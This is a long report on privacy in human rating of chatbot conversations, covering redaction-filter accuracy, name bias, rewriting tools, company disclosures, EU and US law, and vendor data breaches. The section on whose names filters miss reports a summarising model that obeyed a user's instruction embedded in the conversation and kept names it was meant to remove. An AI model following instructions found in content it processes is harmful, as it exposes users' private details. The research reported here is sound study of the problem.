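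The filter estimates how likely each label is for each token. Choosing the likeliest label for every token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose "Martin" has a 60% chance of beginning a name and a 40% chance of being ordinary text, while "Hale" has a 45% chance of ending a name and a 55% chance of being ordinary text. Taken separately, the likeliest labels would begin a name that never ends. A step called Viterbi decoding avoids this by scoring whole sequences and allowing only those that make sense:

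name: 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27

ordinary text: 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22

The name has the higher score, so the filter masks both words.

Developers can adjust the decoding with six settings that make the filter more or less likely to start, continue or end a masked passage. If "Martin" had been a 50–50 case, the scores would have been 0.225 for a name and 0.275 for ordinary text, and the filter would have left the name in. With a setting that cuts the score for ordinary text by a fifth, to 0.22, the filter would mask the name. It would also mask more harmless words, so the setting raises recall but lowers precision.

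### What the published scores measure

OpenAI's main benchmark is a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages. The filter found 98.0% of the tokens that belonged to personal details, and 94.0% of the tokens it flagged were correct. OpenAI then had GPT-5.4 check details that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as personal details that should have been labelled, and no longer counting these as errors helped raise the 94.0% figure to 96.8%. OpenAI did not correct cases where the filter had not flagged a labelled detail, because GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of them.

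Recall was lower on harder tests:

| Test of the public version | Recall |
|---|---|
| Legal and medical questions, before fine-tuning | 79.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% |
| Phone numbers with a cue before them, such as "my home landline number" | 91.9% |
| Phone numbers with no cue | 31.8% |
| Private addresses with a cue before them | 41.4% |
| Private addresses with no cue | 21.4% |
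| Details with digits spelled out as words | 67.4% |

The filter missed more than half of the private addresses, even when nearby words identified them as addresses. The result on the legal and medical dataset is less alarming than it looks because that dataset contains unusual kinds of account number. Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, which is a reason to expect OpenAI's internal version to perform better than the public one. However, some of the improvement probably came from learning the dataset's quirks.

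Recall also varied by language. In a test that placed a cue before each personal detail, recall was 95.6% for English and ranged from 71.5% (Turkish) to 82.1% (Korean) for 11 other languages. Another table in the model card gives 86.3% for what appears to be the same English test, so figures from different tables may not be comparable. On a broader set of synthetic texts, recall ranged from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese.

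In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently tested the public version of the filter on 32 datasets. Recall was about 82% on the medical questions and 81% on the legal ones, close to OpenAI's own figure. It was only 49% on English financial text, partly because the filter missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits, indirect identifiers that help someone trace a person.

Uppala also found that the filter missed almost all people's names in Farsi and Ukrainian. Those texts came from a general collection of encyclopedic and news writing, on which the filter did poorly in English too. Such writing is mostly about public figures, whose names the filter is supposed to leave in, so some of the misses may not be errors. That doesn't explain why the filter did so much better in English than in Ukrainian.

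All these scores depend on what each dataset's creators counted as personal. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a benchmark that labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When they had a language model relabel the data under stricter definitions, the model removed 59–86% of the original labels in five categories, including passports and credit cards. Two other models agreed with only about 70% of a sample of these removals. A developer might still reasonably want to mask YV9022888, since somebody may be able to look it up.

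### From tokens to whole conversations

Token recall measures the share of personal-detail tokens that a filter removes, not the share of conversations that are safe. If a conversation contains 50 tokens of personal detail and the filter misses one, its recall on that conversation is 98%, but the missed token could be the user's surname.

Suppose the filter catches each whole identifier 98% of the time and a conversation contains five. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is:

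1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

If a filter catches 98% of identifiers and its errors are independent, about 9.6% of conversations with five identifiers would still contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster, because the filter can fail repeatedly for the same reason in a conversation that is in Turkish or full of unusual names. If it missed all five identifiers in some conversations and none in the rest, only 2% of conversations would be affected, but those users would have no protection. Independence is close to the worst case for the number of affected conversations, which can't exceed 10% at this recall. At a recall of 79.5%, independent errors would leave an identifier in 68% of conversations.

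Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built bc2, a tool that hides names and signs of race in police reports so that Californian prosecutors can decide whether to charge someone without knowing the person's race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, they compared it with other tools on 1,067 reports, counting a report as a failure if even one name remained. Privacy Filter failed on 66.6% of the reports, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio on 71.3%, and bc2, which uses GPT-4.1, on 2.1%.

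Police reports are long and repeat names often. At 98% recall, a filter would miss at least one mention in about 64% of reports that mention names 50 times. Privacy Filter could therefore fail this often without doing any worse per name than on OpenAI's benchmark. It should fail less often on short chats. The comparison also favours bc2, because Walia and colleagues improved bc2 after studying its mistakes on the same reports.

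### Whose names the filters miss

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming customs. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models for this weakness. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, mineral, bacterium or syndrome, and put them in short texts where either meaning was possible. For example, "Adomite" is a surname that looks like the name of a mineral.

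GPT-5 recognised 97% of common American first names but only 72% of ambiguous names. Human volunteers also struggled with the ambiguous names, recognising 66% of those they saw, compared with 97% of the common ones. Because the researchers chose the ambiguous names to be confusing, the gap is probably smaller for uncommon names in general.

They also recreated parts of Clio, a system in which Anthropic uses Claude to summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. The summaries were supposed to leave out names, but 3.9% contained the ambiguous name. When the user's message also asked the chatbot to keep the name intact, the share rose to 18.2%, apparently because the summarising model followed an instruction meant for the chatbot. Real users often write such instructions, like the vet's request to put her number at the end of the email. Privacy Filter only labels tokens and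 doesn't carry out requests, so it should be less prone to this mistake.

Older research found that error rates differed between ethnic groups. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three masking systems and found the highest error rates for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. For *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) inserted names into 100 templates based on hospital records. On average, the nine tools they tested recognised rare names associated with White people better than more popular names associated with Asian people. Training two of the tools on more varied names reduced the gaps.

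These tools are old, but the studies show why a developer should report recall separately for different groups of names. A filter can reach 98% recall overall and still miss the same few people's names nearly every time.

### Rules, masking and rewriting

Developers can remove identifying details in several ways. The table shows how each might change the vet's sentence "I'm the only night vet in Ellenby and I've just told my boss, Martin Hale, that I'm pregnant." The results are invented.

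| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Rules for phone numbers and email addresses | No change to this sentence |
| Entity masking | I'm the only night vet in [place] and I've just told my boss, [person], that I'm pregnant. |
| Rewriting by a language model | I work nights at a clinic and I've just told my boss that I'm pregnant. |
| Differentially private rewriting | I'm the new city doctor at home and I've never asked my friend, John Smith, that I'm sorry. |

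**Rules** search for fixed patterns, such as digits formatted like a phone number, and sometimes check for a nearby word like "call". They are fast, and anyone can see why a rule masked something. But a rule that masks every seven-digit number will also mask seven-digit order numbers, and no pattern covers all names.

**Entity masking** uses a model to recognise kinds of personal detail from their context. Privacy Filter works this way, and Presidio combines it with rules. Masking leaves the rest of the text as the user wrote it, which is good for rating, but Wen and Li's AGENTDOXX test showed that it also leaves in most indirect identifiers.

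**Rewriting** by a language model can replace an indirect identifier with something vaguer, but it may also change the meaning or invent details. To guard against this, Walia and colleagues' tool rejects any output that differs too much from the original outside the redacted passages. It also uses the same placeholder for a person throughout, which a rater would need in order to see whether the vet's email was addressed to Hale or to somebody else.

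**Differentially private rewriting** adds controlled randomness so that the output reveals only a limited amount about the original. In the version relevant here, software replaces each token with a randomly chosen one. For any two original tokens x and x′ and any replacement y, the method guarantees:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 0, the replacement would be equally likely whatever the original was, so it would reveal nothing. At ε = 10, a replacement can be up to about 22,000 times more likely with one original than with another, which is already a weak guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each token separately, and the possible leakage adds up over a long text.

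### AURA and the 53 interviews

AURA, a rewriting system from May 2026, tries to remove the details that a web search could exploit and keep the rest. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, describe three stages:

1. A language model with web search lists what could identify the speaker. It starts with eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation, and adds others specific to the text, perhaps an unusual project. A model also lists what a researcher would want to keep.
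2. A model guesses these attributes from the text, rewrites the text to prevent the guesses, and repeats this for up to five rounds. The software then compares the result with the original, and masks the passages that changed.
3. A model writes four sets of replacements for only those passages. Other models check how much each version still reveals and how much useful information it has lost. AURA rejects versions that are too specific if it can, then picks the one that reveals least. It considers lost information only to break a tie.

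The third stage might turn a job teaching cookery at a named supermarket chain into work "in food education and catering".

To test AURA, Li and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews and kept the 53 in which it had found a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They processed these 53 with each method and had three AI models try to identify the speakers again:

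| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list of attributes | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
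| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, different underlying models. Adding details specific to each interview made a clear difference. Detailed instructions for a single rewrite protected people less than minimal ones did, perhaps because the detailed ones also told the model what to preserve. Differentially private rewriting protected everyone at ε = 10 by destroying all the information in the text. At ε = 140, the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, and any protection comes from damage to the wording.

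"Information kept" counts pairs of facts, one about the speaker's background and one about what the speaker said. Counted separately, 96–98% of the facts about what speakers said remained after the adaptive versions of AURA were applied, so most of the loss was in facts about their backgrounds. That tradeoff suits a study of opinions about AI, but it is worse for rating the vet's email, because her pregnancy is part of the reason she needs help.

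The sample is small and contains only people whom an agent had already identified. Presidio's failure rate of 49–75% therefore applies to especially vulnerable interviews, and the 26 to 40 people it failed to protect would be only 2–3% of the full 1,250. In AURA's best result, none of the 53 people were identified, but this is consistent with a true rate of just over 5% for interviews like these. The participants also did not confirm that the original matches were right.

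Using AURA on chats would also take far more computing power than one pass through a small filter, because it runs several models on each conversation. Its first stage searches the web for clues from the unredacted text, so the search company could receive some of the details AURA is supposed to hide. A developer could reserve the method for conversations with many indirect identifiers, or skip the search and accept weaker protection.

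### When redaction hides bias

To check for bias, a developer has to compare the answers that different groups of users receive. Masking names removes one of the clearest signals of who belongs to which group. Rewriting can remove another signal, dialect, by turning a message in African American English into standard English. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect often produced a racial gap where names did not. OpenAI warns more generally that excessive redaction can remove context needed for review and auditing.

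Redaction can also make ratings fairer, because a rater who can't see a user's name has less chance to act on a prejudice about it. California requires prosecutors to read redacted reports for this reason. But removing names is not enough to hide someone's race.

Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could tell reports about White arrestees from reports about other arrestees in the same county. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random report about a non-White person above a random report about a White person, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.821 with all the information in the original reports, 0.702 without names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour, and 0.627 when locations and more physical details were also removed. The study simulated perfect redaction and did not test whether people could make the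 same guesses.

If the same is true of chats, masking names might not stop raters from guessing a user's background from other clues and letting it influence them. It would also remove the names analysts need to check for unequal treatment.

### Checking for bias without exposing users

The developer can replace a name with a matched substitute, which is another name that suggests the same gender and ethnicity. For example, one name common among Black American women could replace another. The rater can then see whether an answer relies on a stereotype about the name. However, a real name that the filter missed would also be harder to spot among the substitutes.

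However, someone has to guess the user's background from the name and may guess wrong. The new name may also affect the chatbot's answer if the developer uses the altered message to generate another one. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) reports that language models represent some names better than others, even when the names match in gender and ethnicity. The difference matters much less if the rater sees the chatbot's original answer with only the name changed.

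An analyst can keep each user's gender or ethnicity in a separate file, linked by a code to the masked conversation that raters read. After the raters finish, the analyst compares the ratings across groups. If 20% of men and 30% of women received apologetic emails, about 290 conversations from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

This method uses real conversations without showing raters which group anyone belongs to. But the developer has to ask users for sensitive information or infer it, and the code makes the data easier to link back to them. A gap between groups may also arise without bias, because women and men may have asked for different kinds of email. Using volunteers who agree to provide their details would avoid some of the privacy problem, though they may not be typical users.

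The developer can run the matched-prompt tests described earlier on synthetic messages, so raters don't have to read users' private conversations. The problem of unequally represented names applies here too, so testers should use many names for each group instead of just one.

Synthetic pairs are the best place to start because they expose no real person's details and can show what caused a difference in the chatbot's responses. Real conversations can then suggest biases that testers had not thought of. If a rater notices that the chatbot was strangely apologetic to a vet, a tester could write a similar request from a pregnant baker in an invented town and submit it under a hundred different names. The developer would still need group labels from some willing users to find out whether the same bias affects real conversations.

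## What users are told and what the law requires

Filters miss some identifying details, so users also need to know that a person may read their chats, and to have some say in whether that happens. The large developers all disclose human review somewhere, but the night vet had probably not seen the disclosure before she typed her message.

### What four companies tell users

On its help page, OpenAI tells users that it may send "select portions of content" to trusted service providers "for data annotation and safety purposes". Data annotation is the industry's term for labelling and rating work, so the sentence plausibly covers Project Lily, but a reader who doesn't know the term could assume that software does the work. "Select portions" also sounds modest for a project in which, Cox reported, contractors can see whole conversations. In fairness, the same wording already appeared in an older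 copy of the notice, OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

Of the five chatbots Christakis compared, only Google's Gemini had a warning in the interface itself, telling users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

The table compares the rules for consumer accounts, with business accounts in a separate row.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) | Meta AI |
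|---|---|---|---|---|
| May people read chats? | Yes, including outside contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes, review can be "automated or manual" |
| Training on by default? | Yes | Yes, through a switch preset to "on" | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic may keep and train on the whole conversation | Google may receive the recent conversation, and reviewers may read it | Unclear |
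| Effect of a safety flag | Staff may read the chat whatever the training setting | Staff may read the chat, and Anthropic may use it to train safety tools | People may read the chat for safety reasons | Unclear |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default | Unclear |
| Date of the information | March 2026 | August 2025 to September 2026 | 2025 to February 2026 | May 2025 to March 2026 |

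In August 2025, Anthropic asked existing users to accept new terms in a window where the training switch was already on, so a user could opt in to training just by clicking the accept button. Two accounts of Anthropic's default that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. Constantin reports that Anthropic uses human review for users who switch the setting on, while Christakis counts Claude among the services that train by default.

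Businesses also get more protection from stray feedback clicks. On OpenAI's platform for software developers, feedback sharing is off until an account owner enables it. OpenAI explains that a member who clicks thumbs-down can then choose to share the conversation so far, along with any uploaded files. ChatGPT subscribers don't need anyone else's permission to share feedback.

A business account might not be safer for the vet. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for Europe does not cover content that the company handles for business customers, whose own agreements govern it. If the vet wrote her message on the practice's account, OpenAI would not train on it by default, but the practice would control the data, and Martin Hale might be able to read her complaint about him.

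### Two studies of the companies' policies

King and colleagues at Stanford studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, they took the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other relevant documents. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies that appeared during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They coded the documents against principles from California's privacy law, with some additions from the GDPR.

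They also found that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. OpenAI spread its rules across at least six documents, so a user who read only the main policy would have missed some of the rules.

Christakis compared five chatbots using policies, help pages and screenshots collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Where the documents were ambiguous, Christakis reported the ambiguity as a finding instead of guessing what the company meant, which is sensible because users have no better information. One of the five services did not let users keep their chat history unless they also allowed wider use of their chats.

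OpenAI's current pages support both studies on the main points. According to its page of 13 March 2026, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and its feedback rule matches the override that Christakis found. The Stanford result for Anthropic is harder to date. The part about default training seems to reflect a later update, because Anthropic announced that change three months after May 2025.

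Neither study tested what companies do with the data. A policy that allows human review doesn't show how many chats people read, and the documents wouldn't show whether a company had broken its own policy.

### EU rules from collection to the vendor's screen

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which is OpenAI when the vet uses her own account. A vendor that rates her message is a processor. This fits OpenAI's (2026) description of its vendors as firms that handle personal data only on its instructions and only to do their work for it. If a vendor used the chats to train its own model, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

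**Lawful basis.** A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. Running the chatbot may be necessary for the contract with the user, but improving future models is a different purpose. The realistic grounds for that purpose are consent and "legitimate interests", and OpenAI has relied on legitimate interests for training. A company that uses this ground must show that it has a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. The weighing takes into account what users reasonably expect, which is awkward for OpenAI because some ChatGPT users asked the chatbot to keep their messages secret. Users can also object to this kind of processing, which is partly why opt-outs matter so much in Europe.

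Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and Constantin notes that €9 million of it was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the fine can't be used as evidence that OpenAI's training lacked a legal basis.

When it collects personal data, a controller must tell people its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data (at least by category), and whether the data will leave the EU. This information must be easy to find and understand. A phrase such as "data annotation" names a purpose, but an ordinary user probably wouldn't understand from it that a stranger may read about her pregnancy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who request their data can normally learn the names of the actual recipients. A European user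 could therefore ask OpenAI which vendors received her chats, although the company might answer that it can no longer link the filtered text to her.

The **data minimisation** rule lets a company use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. To rate the vet's email, it may need to know that she is pregnant, but it doesn't need her phone number and probably doesn't need a summary of everything else ChatGPT has stored about her. The rule applies even if a user has consented.

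**Sensitive data.** The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. To process such data, a company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone and needs a further exception, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set. Chat logs closely resemble such a set. A developer can argue that it did not seek the sensitive details and tries to filter them out, but the filters described earlier have no category for pregnancy, which is health data.

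**Contracts and transfers.** A processor must work under a contract that covers confidentiality, security, audits and the return or deletion of data. It needs the controller's permission to pass data to a subcontractor and must bind the subcontractor to the same duties, so rating work can involve a chain of several contracts. Transfers abroad need a further safeguard, for example a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately. For countries without one, such as India, companies mostly rely on standard contract clauses and have to consider whether local law would undermine them. These rules still apply if the file stays on a server in Dublin but a vendor's rater in India can open it.

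### What a coded conversation means for the rater

Developers sometimes suggest that a chat without a username is no longer personal data. The Court of Justice addressed a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

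The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who has them. If Deloitte had no realistic means of identifying the people who wrote the comments, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify those people, and its duty to tell them about the recipient arose when it collected the comments. The court judged that duty from the SRB's position, not Deloitte's. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, which the court interprets in the same way as the matching parts of the GDPR.

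Suppose OpenAI sends a vendor two coded conversations, one asking for a lentil soup recipe and the other from the vet. The recipe request may not be personal data for the vendor, since nothing in it identifies a person. The vet's message almost certainly is, because a rater could find the only night vet in Ellenby with one search. In both cases, as Constantin argues, OpenAI's duty to inform the user arose when it collected the conversation, regardless of whether a contractor could work out who wrote it.

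The ruling also means a vendor that can't identify anyone may owe the user no duties of its own under the GDPR, so the user depends even more on the developer's honesty and the contract between the companies. Courts consider the cost and time that identification would take. AI agents have made identification much cheaper, so a conversation that was anonymous to a vendor in 2022 might not be today.

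### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot treats ethnic groups differently may need to record users' ethnicity, which the GDPR classes as sensitive data (gender is not). The AI Act originally made an exception to the GDPR's restrictions on such data for high-risk systems only. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 extended the exception to other AI systems and models, so the developer of an ordinary chatbot can now rely on it. The processing must still be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias.

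To meet these strict conditions, the developer must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, protect the sensitive data by means such as pseudonymisation, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the data is no longer needed. A company that could find the same bias with matched prompts about invented people would struggle to justify collecting real users' ethnicity.

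The rule against access by other parties fits the separate-file method described earlier, in which raters see the conversation but not the user's group. A developer that sent the file of ethnic labels to a vendor's raters would be taking a legal risk. The exception does not cover ordinary preference ratings, so a company can't use it to keep the vet's health details on the grounds that they might make the chatbot more sympathetic.

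### Three kinds of claim in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so people who object to human review have to use other laws.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements or omissions mislead consumers, and most states have similar laws. King and colleagues note that the commission has made three companies delete both the personal data they used improperly and the algorithms they trained on it. When the study appeared in 2025, the commission had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer. States are now more active. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and they also object to its collection of children's data.

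A deception claim over human review would depend on what the user saw. Disclosing the review on a help page supports the company's defense, but it may not be enough if the rest of the product suggests that no human review takes place. The buyers of Meta's glasses make this kind of argument.

**Wiretapping.** *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a growing number of suits against voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. Federal law generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, and a chatbot company can argue that it is a party to the chat. California's 1967 law generally requires everyone's consent. It also allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 users would come to $500 million. The potential for such large damages helps explain why lawyers keep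 trying to apply the law to new technology.

Wiretapping laws fit the work of raters poorly. One of the main California provisions, section 631, covers reading a message while it is in transit, but a rater reads a stored copy, perhaps days later. Another, section 632, covers recording a confidential conversation. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in *Couture v. OpenAI*, filed in May, relies on both sections, as well as the federal law and the right to privacy in California's constitution. But that case concerns tracking code that allegedly passed users' information to other companies, so a win for the plaintiff would not establish that human review is wiretapping.

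**State privacy laws.** California's privacy act lets residents see, correct and delete their data, and limit some uses of sensitive information. It also lets a company share data with service providers under contract, which is how OpenAI describes its vendors. Individuals can generally sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so a user whose chat reached a rater would have to rely on regulators. Washington's health data law may be more useful to someone like the vet, because it covers reproductive health, requires consent for uses not needed to provide the service, and lets individuals sue.

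### The lawsuit over Project Lily

Soon after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The case is at an early stage, and a judge has to certify the class before the two can represent other users.

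OpenAI will probably argue that the Lily plaintiffs consented by accepting its privacy policy. It made that argument in July when it asked a court to dismiss another suit, over the alleged disclosure of a user's prompts, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). The Lily plaintiffs can reply that nobody consents to something they could not have understood from the policy. The help page's mention of "data annotation" would then be important, as would whether the plaintiffs saw it.

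Users who sue may also have to show that the review affected them. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* describes a suit accusing Google of tracking private communications through Gemini. A federal judge in California dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what harm they might face, but allowed them to try again. ChatGPT users have a similar difficulty, since OpenAI doesn't tell them when a contractor has read their chats. OpenAI's records might show this, but plaintiffs usually get such records only if their case survives the first attempt to dismiss it.

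A separate proposed class action, filed on 13 October, accuses OpenAI of training on millions of children's chats without valid consent (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). The lawsuit concerns training rather than human review, but consent to either is even harder to infer from a privacy policy when the user is a child.

### Opting out or opting in

Companies have a serious argument for leaving the setting on by default. Few people change a default, so an opt-in system would give raters far fewer conversations, and the users who opted in might not resemble the rest. Users also benefit from the ratings. Cox found that contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

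Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and 10,000 of them are about pregnancy at work. Under an opt-out system, 20% of the people in those 10,000 conversations opt out of sharing them, compared with 5% of everyone else. Under an opt-in system, 4% of the people discussing pregnancy at work agree to share, compared with 10% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but people with more to hide would plausibly share less.

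| | Pregnancy conversations available | Share of all available conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate if raters find no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Opt-out | 8,000 | 0.84% | 0.04% |
| Opt-in | 400 | 0.40% | 0.75% |

The last column uses the rule of three and assumes that raters read every available conversation and recognise every failure. With opt-in, the developer could miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in 500 pregnancy conversations. Giving the 400 conversations more weight would correct their share of the total but not reveal problems that only the people who refused encountered.

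This argument has limits. Developers already exclude business customers' data unless those customers opt in, which removes many conversations about work, and they evidently manage without them. They can also invite or pay people from groups that rarely agree to share their conversations, or write synthetic prompts. Under an opt-out system, people who suspect that someone is reading may stop asking about embarrassing things, which also distorts the data.

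Leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence of what users want if they don't know the setting exists. Christakis cites a study by Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A company relying on legitimate interests can still use a preset switch as an opt-out, but it shouldn't say that people who left it on have agreed.

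The choice would be easier if companies let users decide separately about training and human reading. Some users would let software learn from their chats but would not want a stranger to read them. Christakis recommends separate controls for training, analytics and safety, and a rule that clicking a feedback button must not cancel an opt-out without telling the user. Developers could go further and ask for explicit consent before people read chats to improve a model, at least when the chats contain health details or other sensitive data. They would lose some coverage of rare problems, but could recover part of it with volunteers and synthetic prompts. Review of flagged conversations can't depend on consent in the same way, because someone planning an attack would refuse.

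The vet's consent, even if explicit, would not cover Martin Hale, and OpenAI has no practical way to ask for his. People like him have to be protected by data minimisation, which means removing their names before a rater opens the task.

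## How companies limit who reads conversations and for how long

Martin Hale cannot consent to a rater reading about him, so his privacy depends on what the developer and its vendors do. They can have people read fewer conversations, restrict who can open them, and delete them sooner. Each of these limits can also make faults in the model harder to find.

### Sending people fewer conversations

A developer that reads 300 random conversations instead of 3,000 exposes about a tenth as many users. But if raters find no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. Raters can notice that a new model constantly flatters people by reading a few hundred conversations, but a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including a dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

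If companies use volunteers' conversations and invented prompts, raters don't have to read other users' conversations, but both sources leave gaps. People with more to hide are less likely to volunteer, and nobody writes prompts for a problem they haven't thought of. For example, adding more prompts to OpenAI's existing launch tests would probably not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

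A developer can also show raters only part of a conversation, though Cox found that OpenAI's contractors may see all of it. Suppose the night vet mentions her pregnancy in her first message and asks in her ninth whether a lead apron is enough protection when she holds dogs for X-rays. A rater who sees only the ninth message and the reply won't know she is pregnant, and may well mark "yes" as safe.

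Cutting the early messages may also remove less personal detail than expected. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that people disclose most towards the end of a long conversation, which is often the part a rater needs. Software could pick out the earlier messages that matter, but if it missed the one mentioning the pregnancy, the rater would have no way of knowing.

### Controlling who can open a conversation

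Developers publish little about how they control access. Christakis found that OpenAI binds staff and contractors to confidentiality, that Google and Anthropic detach chats from accounts before review, and that xAI and DeepSeek limit access to authorised personnel. A user can't learn from these commitments how many people are authorised or which vendors receive readable text.

The table sets out the main controls a developer could use.

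| Control | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for one task at a time | Raters browsing other conversations | Delays when work changes | Nobody withdraws old permissions |
| Account details stored separately | Raters seeing whose chat it is | Slower help for a user in danger | The text itself identifies the user |
| Secure workspace with copying blocked | Raters pasting a message into a search engine or another chatbot | Raters can't easily check facts | A rater photographs the screen or remembers a name |
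| Conflict check | Raters getting a neighbour's chat | The developer needs to know where raters live, and loses some local knowledge | Friends and relatives live elsewhere too |
| Access logs and audits | Misuse going unnoticed | Staff time, and more surveillance of raters | The rater has already read the chat |

To avoid conflicts of interest, companies could start by not sending chats to raters in the user's region. Raters also need an "I may know this person" button that closes the task without loss of pay, because losing pay would give them a reason to keep reading.

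Access logs are most useful when someone checks them for odd patterns, such as a rater who opens 200 conversations but rates only 20. To detect raters looking up details from conversations on their own phones, an auditor could plant a fake conversation about a made-up clinic and create a web page for it that appears nowhere else. A visit to the page would suggest that someone had looked up the clinic, but wouldn't necessarily identify the person.

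### Two vendor failures

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had run projects for Meta, Google and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters found at least 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages. Some contained confidential training instructions, and others listed contractors' private email addresses or named people suspected of cheating. Strangers could also edit some of the documents, so they could have changed the instructions that raters followed.

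The Scale material that Business Insider described was publicly accessible. Scale said it would investigate and had disabled public sharing from its systems. The material described did not include users' chats, but if a supervisor had pasted a real chat into the guidelines instead of an invented example, that chat would have been public too.

The Mercor breach began in March 2026, when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, free third-party software that connects applications to AI services, and used it to collect passwords and keys. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that the attack had affected it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

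The Mercor breach allegedly exposed source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on court filings and the hackers' claims. The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, and the exposed data included contractors' biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

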